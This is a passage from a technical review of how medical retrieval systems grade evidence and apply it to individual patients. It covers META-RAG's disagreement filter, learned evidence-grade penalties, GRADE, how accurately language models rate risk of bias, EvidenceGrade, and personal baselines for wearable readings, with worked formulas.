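If all the studies were measuring the same true effect, *Q* would be about *k* − 1 on average, just from chance. The formulas treat anything above that as real disagreement and convert it into τ², the variance between studies:

τ² = (*Q* − (*k* − 1)) / (Σ *w*ᵢ − Σ *w*ᵢ² / Σ *w*ᵢ), or 0 if this is negative

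META-RAG adapts the formulas to text by turning each possible answer into a claim and having a language model label every article as supporting the claim (*y*ᵢ = 1), opposing it (*y*ᵢ = 0) or irrelevant (no number). Because most articles don't report standard errors, Sun and colleagues assume every study has the same variance. A trial of 10,000 people therefore counts as much as one of 30, and a strong effect counts as much as a weak one.

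Suppose ten studies bear on the claim that a raised heart rate with a reduced RMSSD points to an infection. Eight support it, two oppose it, and the assumed variance is 0.1, so that every weight is 10. Then

- θ = 0.8
- *Q* = 10 × (8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²) = 16
- τ² = (16 − 9) / (100 − 10) ≈ 0.078

The software then leaves out one study at a time and recalculates τ². Δᵢ is the share by which τ² falls when study *i* is left out. Without one of the two dissenting studies, τ² falls to 0.011, so Δᵢ is about 86%. Without one of the eight supporting studies, τ² rises to 0.094, so Δᵢ is about −21%. A study stays if its Δᵢ is below a limit *M* or its reliability *r* exceeds a second limit, *R*c. With *M* at 50% and *R*c at 4, for example, a dissenting study with *r* = 5 would stay and one with *r* = 3 would be removed.

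The same calculation for other splits shows which disagreements the filter acts on.

| Studies for and against | τ² | Change in τ² without one dissenter | Change in τ² without one supporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 0.178 | none | none |
| 6 and 4 | 0.167 | −10% | +7% |
| 7 and 3 | 0.133 | −29% | +13% |
| 8 and 2 | 0.078 | −86% | +21% |

At a limit of 50%, the filter would keep three dissenting studies, but if there were only two, both would be at risk of removal. It therefore tends to remove dissenting studies when they are a small minority and keep them when the evidence is more evenly split. It never tests the reliability of a study that agrees with the majority, however weak its methods, because removing that study would only increase the disagreement. A low *r* still lowers the study's final ranking. This approach is sensible if the minority studies are mistaken, but if the majority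 exists because researchers prefer to publish positive results, the filter removes the most useful papers.

The filter's real effect is hard to predict for two reasons. First, the paper gives no values for *M*, *R*c or the assumed variance, and the variance matters a great deal. If it is 0.2 instead of 0.1, the eight-to-two split gives a τ² of zero, and Δᵢ becomes zero divided by zero. Second, the published algorithm repeats the test for each answer option and keeps any article that passes for at least one, so a study that contradicts the others on infection could be kept because it agrees with them on something else.

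### Results on exam questions

Sun and colleagues tested META-RAG with Qwen-2.5 models of five sizes on 5,000 multiple-choice questions from a medical exam dataset. Each question had five options, so guessing would score 20%.

| Model size | No evidence | Retrieved evidence in random order | META-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 24.6% | 23.8% | 25.0% |
| 1.5 billion | 35.1% | 28.8% | 30.8% |
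| 7 billion | 50.6% | 47.2% | 51.0% |
| 14 billion | 58.4% | 56.9% | 60.9% |
| 32 billion | 62.1% | 60.3% | 64.3% |

Retrieved evidence in random order lowered the score at every model size. With META-RAG, the models scored higher than they did without evidence, except the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which did best with no evidence. The researchers suspect it had memorized the questions during training. With 5,000 questions, each score has a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points, so the largest model's 2.3-point gain over no evidence is probably real, while the 7-billion model's 0.5-point gain could be chance. The comparison also slightly favors retrieval, because the table shows the best result from trying one, two, three and four articles, whereas the models without evidence were tested once.

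The abstract reports an improvement of up to 11.4%. This figure comes from a smaller test with Llama-3.0-8B, which scored 44.0% with META-RAG and 32.6% with randomly ordered evidence. The model scored 38.7% without any evidence, so META-RAG improved on no retrieval by only 5.3 points. The 32.6% is also doubtful, because the model's results with random evidence are identical on two datasets for every number of articles. One set is probably a copying error.

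To see which parts of the method mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 44.0% |
| Without reliability scores | 40.0% |
| Without the disagreement filter | 38.7% |
| Without applicability scores | 34.7% |

With 300 questions, the difference between two such scores has a margin of error of about 8 points, if the two sets of answers are independent. Only the loss from removing applicability is larger than that. The sample may have been only 150 questions, since every accuracy in this comparison corresponds to a whole number of questions out of 150, and that would raise the margin to about 11 points. When the model received two articles instead of one, the versions without reliability scores or without the filter did slightly better than the full method. The test suggests that fit to the patient matters most, but it can't show that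 reliability scores or the filter help.

Exam questions are also a poor test of ranking by study quality. The paper's example concerns a pregnant woman with diabetes who may give birth at 30 weeks, and the correct option describes how a treatment acts on the lungs of the fetus. A textbook answers this better than any trial. Each question also has one agreed answer, so discarding a minority view rarely lowers the score, but for a real patient, the right answer may be that researchers disagree. Sun and colleagues add that GPT-4o-mini scores above 90% without evidence and may gain nothing from their method.

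### Learning how much study design should count

All the models in those tests are small and date from 2024. In *From Evidence-Based Medicine to Knowledge Graph*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeek-V3, which is much larger but also dates from 2024 and is far behind the best models of late 2026. Their system answers questions about sports rehabilitation. They graded every document in the corpus from A to E based on its abstract: A for guidelines and expert consensus, B for systematic reviews and meta-analyses, C for randomised trials, D for cohort studies and E for everything else.

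META-RAG's points come from a fixed scale, whereas Zhang and colleagues let data decide how much a grade is worth. Their re-ranking method, BETR, gives each passage the score

score = *a* × *s* + *u*

where *s* is the passage's relevance to the question, *a* is a scaling factor and *u* is a penalty for its grade. Grade A has no penalty, and each lower grade has a penalty at least as large as the one above it. To set the numbers, the software examined pairs of passages in which one supported the reference answer and the other did not. It adjusted *a* and the penalties until the supporting passages tended to come out on top. The calculation starts from the assumption that grades make no difference and departs from it only as far as the data require.

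The learned value of *a* was 1.035. Suppose the penalty is 0 for a guideline and 0.5 for a cohort study. A guideline passage with a relevance of 1.0 then scores 1.04 and ranks above a cohort passage with a relevance of 1.3, which scores 0.85. If the cohort passage had a relevance of 3.0, it would score 2.61 and rank first. Grade therefore decides the order when passages are close in relevance, but a large difference in relevance outweighs it.

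On 327 questions that the method had not seen, it raised the position of better-graded studies:

| Measure | Relevance only | Hand-set penalties | Learned penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting passages in the top 12 that came from grades A or B | 36.2% | 41.8% | 47.3% |
| Pairs in which the supporting passage ranked higher | 52.3% | 58.6% | 64.1% |

The relevance-only figures show that similarity scores do not reflect study design. Ranking by relevance alone did little better than chance even at putting supporting passages first, although all the candidates had already passed a relevance search.

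The written answers hardly changed, however. When the researchers removed BETR from the full system, the share of key facts covered fell from 0.830 to 0.822 and faithfulness from 0.819 to 0.818. The largest drop, from 0.788 to 0.768, was in how well the answers matched the question's population, treatment, comparison, outcome and time frame. With 327 questions, a change of 0.02 could be due to chance.

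Zhang and colleagues reply that they designed the method to promote better evidence, not to improve the answers. That is fair, because a clinician who follows the references will find better ones. The measures also did not capture whether an answer stated how certain the evidence is, which is where better studies should make a difference. But for a model of this size, there is no good evidence that quality-aware ranking makes the text more accurate. The method also ignores differences within a grade, so a careful trial and a careless one get the same penalty.

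### Different questions need different ladders

Both systems rank study designs in a fixed order. BETR can learn that a cohort study is as good as a randomised trial, but the constraint on its penalties prevents it from learning that a cohort study is better. This causes little trouble in sports rehabilitation, where most questions are about treatment, but a signal finding usually raises other questions, such as what it indicates now and what it predicts.

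The Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine's 2011 levels of evidence, which Zhang and colleagues cite as a basis for their grades, rank studies separately for each kind of question. Systematic reviews rank highest for diagnosis, prognosis and treatment, but the best type of single study differs among the three.

| Question about the invented patient | Kind | Best single study |
|---|---|---|
| Does this reading mean he has an infection now? | Diagnosis | Cross-sectional study in which everyone has both the wristband reading and a reliable test for infection, each judged without knowledge of the other |
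| Do men with such a change go on to develop heart disease? | Prognosis | Cohort study that follows people from a common early point |
| Would cutting out alcohol bring his heart rate back down? | Treatment | Randomised trial |

A system that uses one evidence hierarchy for every question would rank a randomised trial of a heart drug above a cohort study that answers the prognosis question directly. META-RAG would penalise the cohort study twice, because it gets fewer points for its type and then scores poorly on the questions about randomisation and blinding, and squaring widens the gap. Zhao and colleagues also give the greatest weights to evidence level and study quality when ranking brain-scan studies, so a hierarchy that doesn't suit the question would strongly affect their ranking too.

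For diagnostic studies, reviewers use a checklist called QUADAS-2, which covers patient selection, the test under study, the reference test that establishes the truth, and the flow and timing of the tests. Reviewers answer detailed questions about each part and rate its risk of bias as low, high or unclear. They also rate the first three parts separately for applicability, according to *Digital Tools for Mild Cognitive Impairment*, a review of digital tests for early memory problems. META-RAG instead multiplies soundness and applicability into one number.

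Suppose a study reports that a wristband detects infections with 90% accuracy. A reviewer using QUADAS-2 would ask whether the researchers enrolled people consecutively or compared very ill people with very healthy ones, which makes any test look more accurate. The reviewer would also ask whether the researchers fixed the RMSSD cut-off beforehand or chose the value that worked best in their own data. QUADAS-2 has no question about whether the study was randomised.

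### Treating disagreement as information

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development and Evaluations) is the most widely adopted method for grading evidence, according to BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* (2017). The GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* traces it to an informal collaboration that began in 2000. GRADE rates the certainty of all the evidence on one outcome together as high, moderate, low or very low, whereas META-RAG scores articles one by one.

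For questions about the effect of a treatment, randomised trials start at high. Reviewers then lower the rating for any of five reasons, listed in *Evidence Mapping, Certainty Appraisal, and Acupoint Prescription Pattern Mining of Acupuncture*, a review of treatments for swallowing problems after a stroke:

- risk of bias in the studies
- inconsistency, when results disagree
- indirectness, when the people, treatments or outcomes differ from those in the question
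- imprecision, when there are too few data
- publication bias, when studies with unwelcome results stay unpublished

GRADE normally starts evidence from observational studies at low certainty. In *Mitral Valve Prolapse and Anxiety Disorders*, for example, the reviewers started at low and considered raising the rating for a large association, a dose–response pattern, or hidden factors that probably weakened the observed link. For questions about prognosis, GRADE's guidance starts cohort studies at high, because forecasting what will happen to people doesn't require assigning them to groups.

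GRADE and META-RAG treat conflicting studies in opposite ways. With eight studies for infection and two against, a GRADE reviewer keeps all ten and looks for an explanation, such as a different device or an older group of people. If there is none, the reviewer lowers the certainty and changes the wording from "probably" to "may". META-RAG may delete the two, leaving the language model with eight studies that agree and no evidence of the conflict. The DerSimonian–Laird formulas themselves were meant to preserve disagreement. In ordinary meta-analysis, researchers add τ² to every study's variance, which makes the pooled result less certain. For the ten studies, this would raise the standard error from 0.10 to 0.13 without removing any of them.

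One argument for the filter is that contradictory passages confuse language models, especially small ones. Sun and colleagues observed that models sometimes selected articles closer to the correct answer but scored no better with them, which they attribute to conflicting evidence among those articles. But an interpretation for a clinician has to mention a real conflict, so it would be better to label the disagreement than to remove it.

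*Propagating construction-time knowledge quality into medical question answering* (2026) describes a prompt along these lines. The software sorts statements from clinical guidelines into three quality tiers and shows the tiers to the language model. Core statements are the main basis of the answer, extended ones provide support, and the prompt marks exploratory ones as needing verification so that the model does not present them as settled. Stricter rules apply to exploratory statements about doses, side effects and reasons to avoid a drug. The same method could label the two dissenting studies as "opposes the claim, sound methods", if something can judge the methods correctly.

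### How accurately software grades studies

PubMed's publication labels make it easy to do a first sort by design, but grading studies on anything beyond those labels is harder. Tziakouri and Menolascina's imaging system filters its search results by GRADE principles. They cite 2021 research in which machine learning predicted the quality of evidence with 60–70% accuracy from features such as design and sample size.

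Judging risk of bias requires reading the whole paper. Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, gave four models of early 2025 the full text of 200 trials and compared their ratings with those in published reviews. Half the reviews used RoB 1, the older risk-of-bias tool of Cochrane, a network that produces systematic reviews. The other half used its successor, RoB 2. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

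κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If a model and a reviewer agree on 70% of trials and chance alone would give 60%, κ is (0.70 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Agreement between the models and the reviewers (κ) was 0.27 to 0.39 with RoB 1, but only 0.06 to 0.13 with RoB 2, little better than chance. Nyrhi and colleagues put the usual agreement between trained people using RoB 2 at 0.15 to 0.20, so part of the problem is that the reference ratings are unstable. The models tended to report concerns about trials that the reviewers considered sound. Their ratings also varied when the researchers repeated the task, with a κ of 0.34 to 0.52 between runs on RoB 2. A patient's report could therefore cite different studies from one run to the next for no medical reason.

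Models do better when the criteria are explicit. *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* cites earlier work in which accuracy exceeded 85% on a simplified checklist that relies on finding explicit statements in the text. RoB 2 requires more judgment, but its fixed rules turn answers to detailed questions into a proposed rating. A program can apply those rules, so the model only has to answer the questions. This would prevent overall ratings that don't follow from a model's own answers, a fault that *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) aims to measure with a new benchmark.

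Training on the task also helps. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Fine-Tuned Large Language Model Workflow to Support Risk of Bias Assessment*, trained a small model on 4,321 RoB 1 judgments from published reviews. Clinicians selected the relevant passages, and the model used them to rate the risk of bias and quoted its evidence. On 161 judgments from 24 new trials, it was right 73–74% of the time, compared with 52–60% before training. But the correct rating was "low risk" for 110 of the 161 judgments, so always answering "low risk" would have scored 68%.

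Two clinicians then checked every rating, and accuracy rose to 82.0% and 84.5%. Neither changed a correct rating to a wrong one, but one corrected 13 of 42 errors and the other 18 of 43, so each missed more than half.

These tests cover randomised trials, and the studies that matter for signal findings have had less attention. *Risk of Bias Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies Using QUADAS 2* (Leucuța, Urda-Cîmpean and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on the checklist's 11 questions for each of ten diagnostic studies. On average, the models answered 73% of the questions correctly and with sound reasoning, though this is a rough figure because there were only ten studies. Some of the mistakes would matter for wristband research, such as treating cut-offs that researchers had calculated from their own results as if they had been fixed in advance. The models also treated common tests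 as necessarily accurate, and in one case classified a study as case-control because the paper described it that way, although its methods showed otherwise.

A newer model, GPT-5-mini, did no better on observational research. In *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health*, it rated the risk of bias in 128 studies of industrial chemicals and health, using passages that people had selected. Its ratings matched the agreed ratings 64.5% of the time, compared with 87.5–91.4% for individual human reviewers.

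Errors of this size can change a ranking. In the invented example, the cohort study ranked first with *r* = 5 and *T* = 0.6. If the software had marked it one point too low, its score would have fallen from 15 to 4² × 0.6 = 9.6, behind the review of young athletes at 10.8. Squaring *r* magnifies errors in the least dependable number in the formula. Until automatic grading improves, it would be safer to use a coarser scale, perhaps with three levels, and not square *r*.

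### Grading a whole body of evidence

Grading all the evidence on a question, as GRADE does, is a different task from ranking individual studies. *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) tests it with 65 treatment questions from 50 new Cochrane reviews. Four open-weight models searched PubMed and a European counterpart, then stated the effect, its certainty and the known harms. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 1, using criteria that Gumus drafted and physicians have not finished reviewing.

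When the models could find the Cochrane review itself, they scored 0.84 to 0.90 and missed the certainty level by more than one step in only 2–4% of attempts. That criterion is lenient, since a program that always answered "moderate" would pass on 55 of the 65 questions. Wording was a bigger problem. In 19–33% of attempts, depending on the model, it did not suit the certainty level, and 78% of these answers were too strong. For low-certainty evidence, where the text should have included a word such as "may", the wording failed in 48% of attempts. In most of these cases the model had named an acceptable certainty level and then described the effect as if the evidence were better, so a correct grade in a report doesn't ensure suitably cautious wording.

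In a second test, Gumus hid the reviews on 40 of the questions and blocked papers that had appeared after the reviewers' search. Average scores fell to between 0.32 and 0.57. Many attempts used up their allowed steps without giving an answer, but even the completed answers averaged only 0.56 to 0.64. Errors in rating certainty also changed direction. Of 17 failed answers Gumus examined, ten rated the evidence as less certain than the reviewers had, and two rated it as more certain.

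The models did well mainly because they could find and repeat what human experts had concluded. Even in the first test, they retrieved only 4–6% of the papers that the reviews cited. This suggests that a system interpreting patient measurements should look for an existing graded review before grading individual studies. But no one has written such a review for most combinations of a wristband reading and a personal baseline, so the system will often face the same conditions as in Gumus's second test.

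Human checking can be reserved for the hardest cases. *GUIDE* (2026), a system for drafting clinical guidelines, has two AI agents separately rate the certainty of the same evidence and calls in human experts when the ratings differ. This saves work but misses errors that both agents make. Such errors are likely to be common, because most of the models in Nyrhi and colleagues' test erred in the same direction.

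### EvidenceGrade

OpenEvidence (2026), which runs a medical search engine that answers clinicians' questions, announced a feature called EvidenceGrade on July 10, 2026. It automatically grades the published evidence behind each answer as the clinician reads it, using a method that builds on GRADE. The company argues that formal reviews exist for only a fraction of the questions that come up in practice, and that AI summaries obscure differences between strong and weak sources.

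Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence launches medical AI copilot feature that grades medical evidence* describes how the feature works, based on an interview with OpenEvidence's founder, Daniel Nadler. The software first checks whether a question is suitable for grading, then scores all retrieved papers for quality, certainty and relevance. A trained model assigns a letter grade based on the strength of the study designs, the consistency and precision of the results, and how directly they apply to the question.

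| Grade | Evidence behind the answer |
|---|---|
| A | The best achievable designs for the question, such as randomised trials, rigorous reviews, well-conducted prospective cohorts, or current guidelines with strong recommendations |
| B | Suitable designs with notable limitations, such as modest numbers, or observational studies applied to a treatment question |
| C | Weaker designs, such as narrative reviews or expert opinion, or stronger designs with several serious limitations |
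| D | Case reports, laboratory work or reasoning from mechanisms |
| U | No grade possible |

This grading system suits signal findings better than a single hierarchy of study designs because its top grade includes the phrase "for the question." A good cohort study can rightly earn an A on a prognosis question but only a B on a treatment question. The grade therefore depends on whether the software correctly identifies the kind of question, and a query about a raised heart rate could be any of the three kinds.

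EvidenceGrade also fills a gap in OpenEvidence's earlier "Why Cited" labels. The company says these labels mark a source as highly relevant, from a top journal, or less than a year old. None of them describes the study's methods.

The letters are easy to misread, partly because different grading systems do not share a standard, according to Mount Sinai's library guide *Evidence Grades*. Expert consensus gets an A from Zhang and colleagues, while expert opinion gets a C in EvidenceGrade. The grade also describes how well the evidence answers the question as typed, so an answer with an A could still be wrong for the invented patient if he had just stopped taking a beta-blocker and the doctor didn't mention it.

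It is unclear how accurate the grades are. The announcement does not report how often they match expert reviewers' judgments, and no independent test seems to have appeared by early December 2026. A test could compare EvidenceGrade with Cochrane's certainty ratings on the same questions. It would have to hide Cochrane reviews from the software, as Gumus did, because OpenEvidence shows them to its users through a partnership. Otherwise, the test might only measure how well the software finds grades that human reviewers have already given.

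## When a published result or cut-off applies to an individual patient

A study can be correctly graded as strong evidence and still be of little use for a particular patient. Its participants may differ from the patient, or its conclusion may depend on a cut-off that doesn't suit the patient's age, medicines or device. Neither a keyword match nor an evidence level reveals these problems, so a system has to check for them after the search.

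### Scoring how closely a study's people match the patient

META-RAG has a language model judge applicability, whereas Zhao and colleagues calculate it. Their Brain AI Scientist ranks studies by quality, keeps the top few, and then scores how closely each remaining study's participants resemble the patient. A study removed in the first step stays excluded even if its participants closely match the patient. Tiny differences in quality score can decide which studies are kept. In the autism case, 12 of the 27 ranked studies scored between 2.61 and 2.70. The top study scored 0.002 higher than the next five because extra points for its journal outweighed its smaller sample.

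For a continuous variable such as age or IQ, the software treats the study's participants as a bell curve with the reported mean μ and standard deviation σ. It takes the height of that curve at the patient's value *x*:

*f*(*x*) = 1 / (σ√(2π)) × exp(−(*x* − μ)² / 2σ²)

For a category such as sex, it takes the share of participants in the patient's category and adds half a person to every category so that none counts as zero:

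*p* = (*n* + 0.5) / (*N* + 0.5*K*)

Here *n* is the number of participants in the patient's category, *N* is the total and *K* is the number of categories. The matching score is the product of all these numbers.

The patient in the published case is a 10-year-old boy. A study with a mean age of 10 and a standard deviation of 1 scores 0.40 for age, and one with the same mean and a standard deviation of 4 scores 0.10. This is reasonable because more of the first study's children are close to his age, as a proportion of the total. But the score doesn't account for the number of participants. If the first study had 30 children, about 20 would be within a year of his age. If the second had 400, about 79 would be, but it would still score a quarter as much as the first.

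The more serious problem is that each additional variable multiplies the score by another number, usually below 1. The boy is left-handed and has an IQ of 127. An invented study of 40 children would score as follows.

| What the study reports | Factor | Score so far |
|---|---|---|
| Age: mean 10, SD 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Sex: 32 boys | 0.79 | 0.32 |
| IQ: mean 110, SD 15 | 0.014 | 0.0044 |
| Handedness: 4 left-handed | 0.11 | 0.0005 |

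If the researchers had published only the children's age, the same study would have kept its score of 0.40, about 800 times the score it received. Even a perfect match on IQ would multiply the score by only 0.027, because that is the highest point of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15.

Whether this happens in practice depends on how the software treats missing variables. The instructions for reading papers leave unreported details blank, and Zhao and colleagues give no rule for scoring a blank. If the software skips blanks, thorough reporting lowers a study's rank. For categorical variables with no counts, the formula gives a neutral value of 1/*K*, which is 0.5 for sex. It gives no such value for age or IQ. The simplest fix would be to compare studies only on variables that all of them report and to tell the language model which details are unknown.

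The formula also treats the variables as independent. The boy has three IQ scores (full-scale, verbal and performance), so a paper that reports all three could lose points three times for much the same difference. Medication often matters more than handedness but may not count at all. Zhao and colleagues list medication among the things they compare, but the template for extracting demographic details has a field for handedness and none for medication.

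### From group averages to one person

Even a study of people exactly like the patient reports average results for a group. Zhao and colleagues interviewed four specialists in psychiatry and brain imaging about why scan findings rarely reach the clinic, and one of the four barriers they identified was that group findings give limited guidance for individuals.

In *Performance of Conventional EEG Biomarkers Across Different Clinical Phases*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared EEG markers of depression in 24 people in an acute episode, 23 people whose acute symptoms had eased 6 to 24 months earlier, and 27 healthy people. A marker that could track one patient's recovery should move steadily from the acute value, through the recovering value, to the healthy one. Almost none of the markers did this. For example, the average strength of connections between brain areas was highest in the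 healthy group but lowest in the recovering group.

If a system retrieved a study reporting that depression weakens these connections, and a patient's connections then weakened further, it would probably report a worsening, although the patient might be recovering. The best candidate for a useful marker was the N170, an electrical response about 170 milliseconds after a person sees a word. Its values were in the expected order, but the difference between the groups was not significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.084 and 0.089).

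A weakness of the study is that its three groups contained different people, with average ages of 19 in the acute group, 31 in the recovering group and 25 in the healthy group. Brain recordings change with age, so age could explain some of the irregular patterns. Yan and colleagues attribute the irregular patterns to differences between individuals and recommend following the same people over time.

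A relationship found by comparing different people can reverse when the same people are followed over time. People who exercise a lot tend to have a lower resting heart rate than people who don't, but anyone's heart rate rises during exercise. If a study finds that people with a low RMSSD develop more heart disease, it doesn't follow that a fall in one man's RMSSD over one night raises his risk. For the invented patient, the system needs studies that tracked changes within people, and few search terms separate these from other studies.

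### Thresholds, reference ranges and baselines

A measurement can look normal or abnormal depending on the comparison.

- An absolute threshold is a fixed cut-off for everyone, whatever their usual value or the device they use.
- A reference range covers the values usual in healthy people, by convention the middle 95%. One healthy person in 20 falls outside it on a single test, and the share grows with every test added.
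- A personal baseline comes from the patient's own earlier readings.

Suppose a rule classes any RMSSD under 20 ms as abnormal. If a patient's RMSSD fell from 41 to 24 ms, the rule would miss the drop, even though it is a large change for him. The same rule would flag another man every night if his RMSSD had been 18 ms for as long as he had worn a wristband, even though he may be perfectly well.

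### Why cut-offs fail outside the study that produced them

The first reason is the device and its software. If a wristband misses one heartbeat, the software records one gap of 1,620 ms instead of two of 810 ms, which creates two false differences of 810 ms. In a five-minute recording at 74 beats per minute, that error would raise an RMSSD of 24 ms to about 64 ms. Manufacturers remove such errors by different rules, and some average a whole night while others use only part of it. A cut-off derived from chest electrodes may not hold for a wristband.

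Even the limits for detecting bad recordings are specific to one device. *ERIA* (2026), an agent that writes reports on brain recordings, treats any sample of 800 microvolts or more as clipped, meaning beyond what the equipment could record properly. The seven-electrode system in *What the LLM Should Not Say* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses a limit of 100 microvolts to detect noise. Xu and colleagues state that their limits are engineering rules of thumb for their own software and have no clinical meaning. If a search engine returned either number without this context, readers could easily misuse it.

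Age and medication also shift the usual value. Heart rate variability tends to fall with age, so an RMSSD of 24 ms would be low for most 20-year-olds but ordinary for many 58-year-olds. A resting heart rate of 74 could be high for a patient who takes a beta-blocker but typical for people who take no medication.

A third problem arises when researchers choose the cut-off from the same data they use to test it. Suppose a marker is unrelated to illness, and researchers try every possible cut-off in both directions on 20 ill and 20 healthy people. On average, the best cut-off will classify just over 60% of them correctly. Trying several markers, or several ways of cleaning the signal, raises the figure further. Only testing on new people removes this bias.

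Many early studies compare very ill people with very healthy ones. If the two groups' values form bell curves centred just over two standard deviations apart, a cut-off at the midpoint classifies 85% of each group correctly. In ordinary practice, the ill people have milder disease and those without it have other health problems, so the curves might be only one standard deviation apart. The best cut-off would then classify about 69% of each group correctly.

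### What a positive result means

The 85% in the last example describes people whose condition the researchers already knew. Sensitivity is the share of ill people whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people whom it leaves alone. A patient with a flagged result needs a different number, the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who are really ill:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

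Prevalence is the share of tested people who have the illness. The results below are for 2,000 people and a test with 85% sensitivity and 85% specificity.

| Prevalence | Ill people flagged | Healthy people flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 850 of 1,000 | 150 of 1,000 | 85% |
| 5% | 85 of 100 | 285 of 1,900 | 23% |
| 1% | 17 of 20 | 297 of 1,980 | 5% |

A study that recruits equal numbers of ill and healthy people matches the first row by design. Wristband users at home are closer to the second or third row. If the test's real accuracy is 69%, as in the milder comparison, the predictive value at 5% prevalence falls from 23% to about 11%. A language model could correctly quote "85% accurate" from a sound paper and still leave the patient believing he is probably ill, when the chance is less than one in four.

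A negative result from the same test is more useful. At 5% prevalence, the test leaves 1,630 people unflagged, and 15 of them (under 1%) are ill. But a wristband repeats its test every night, so at 85% specificity a healthy person would receive about 55 false alarms a year.

The system can only do this calculation if it has the prevalence among people like the patient, which accuracy studies often don't report. It therefore needs a second search for how common the condition is among people his age who are not already in a hospital. If it finds no such study, the system should report that the chance of illness after a positive reading is unknown.

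### How large a change has to be

Comparison with a personal baseline needs a rule for separating real change from ordinary variation. Hospital laboratories use the reference change value, the smallest difference between two results that chance would rarely produce:

reference change value = 1.96 × √2 × coefficient of variation

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The factor √2 is there because both results vary, and 1.96 sets the limit so that chance alone exceeds it 5% of the time if the values follow a bell curve. The invented patient's RMSSD has a mean of 41 ms and a standard deviation of 6 ms:

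- coefficient of variation: 6 / 41 = 14.6%
- reference change value: 1.96 × 1.414 × 14.6% = 40.6%
- his fall: (41 − 24) / 41 = 41.5%

The fall only just exceeds the limit. His heart rate rose by 19.4%, well above its reference change value of 13.4%.

The result for RMSSD is less doubtful than its narrow margin suggests. The formula compares two single results, but the system compares one night with the average of 60 nights, which varies very little. Replacing √2 with √(1 + 1/60) lowers the limit to 28.9%. RMSSD also tends to have a long upper tail, so laboratories can use logarithms instead. For two single results, the logarithmic formula requires a fall of 33% or a rise of 50%. His change is well beyond the limit under either calculation.

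A rule with a 5% error rate produces about 18 false alarms a year when software applies it every night. To reduce these, the system could wait for a second unusual night, or require both heart rate and RMSSD to change, as they did here, but either choice would delay or miss some real changes. The limit also depends on an estimate of the patient's variation. With 60 nights of data, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 5.1 to 7.3 ms, which puts the reference change value between 34% and 50%. Reports should therefore avoid treating 40.6% as an exact cut-off.

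A statistically unusual change is also not necessarily harmful. The reference change value shows that the patient's heart rate variability probably changed, but not why.

### Personal baselines in working systems

*AskWearables* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes software that answers questions about a person's wearable data. It calculates the median and the interquartile range (the middle half of the values) from the last 28 valid days. It needs at least 14 such days and drops days with less than 60% of the expected data. It starts again when the user changes device, to avoid comparing one manufacturer's numbers with another's.

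The software labels a value inside the interquartile range "within usual". For a value outside it, the software measures the distance from the nearer edge in range-widths. Up to half a width counts as a slight departure, up to one and a half widths as a moderate one, and anything beyond that as "far" from usual. If the invented patient's last 28 days resemble his 60-day record and follow a bell curve, the range runs from about 37 to 45 ms. His 24 ms is 1.6 widths below the lower edge, so the software would label it "far below usual". A healthy person whose values follow a bell curve would get a "far" label on fewer than 1% of days.

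Users can also ask the software to count the days on which a value meets a fixed condition. For both comparisons, tested code does the arithmetic and the language model receives a short summary. Across nine models and 100 questions on simulated people, answers were 14 points more accurate with this method than when the models read the raw record. The gain fell to about 7 points when Kodathala and colleagues excluded runs that hit an output limit and one question whose correct answer used the software's own rule. These results show that software calculates better than language models do, but not that 28 days or these labels are the best choice medically.

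Other systems use personal history less precisely. *WEQA* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that chooses among analysis tools and prediction models for each question. When the user has an unlabeled history, the agent uses models that interpret new values relative to that history. A final step checks whether sensor evidence supports the main claims and lowers the stated confidence when the evidence is weak. The agent was 24% more accurate than the systems it was compared with, but this result is for the whole design and gives little evidence of how much the personal baseline helped.

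By contrast, Huh and colleagues give their language model the patient's heart rate, RMSSD and two related values. They list none of his earlier recordings among the inputs, so the model can only compare him with other people. *ERIA* can store notes about a patient for later use, but its developers switched this feature off in every benchmark test, so the effect of the notes is unknown.

### Wearable As Graph

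Lu, Abbasian and Rahmani (2026), in *Query-Conditioned Graph Retrieval for Contextualized LLM Reasoning in Personalized Wearable Data*, use changes in a person's own data to guide retrieval. Their system, Wearable As Graph, is a network whose nodes are health measures, such as heart rate or sleep. Each node holds a description, a typical range and recommendations drawn from the literature, trusted websites and a medical vocabulary. When a user asks about one measure, the system also selects linked measures to give the language model.

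Two kinds of weight decide this. The long-term weight estimates how strongly two measures are related, and it combines general knowledge, patterns across many people and the user's own history. The short-term weight depends on how far a linked measure has recently strayed from the user's own mean. The software averages the distance, in standard deviations, over the period of the question to get ζ, then calculates

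short-term weight = (2η − 1)ζ + (1 − η)

where η is an openness score from 0 for a yes-or-no question to 1 for an exploratory one. A language model sets η from the wording. For the invented patient's RMSSD, ζ is 2.8 for last night. If his step count was ordinary, its ζ might be 0.5.

| Question | η | Weight of RMSSD | Weight of step count |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Why might my heart rate be up?" | 1 | 2.8 | 0.5 |
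| In between | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "Was my heart rate normal last night?" | 0 | −1.8 | 0.5 |

The formula works well for the open question because it brings in the fallen RMSSD without the user mentioning it. For the closed question, it ranks RMSSD below the step count because RMSSD is abnormal. The long-term weight might still offset this, but a worried patient is quite likely to ask a yes-or-no question, and it would be safer never to let a large deviation lower a measure's rank. The distance also has no sign, so a rise and a fall in RMSSD get the same weight.

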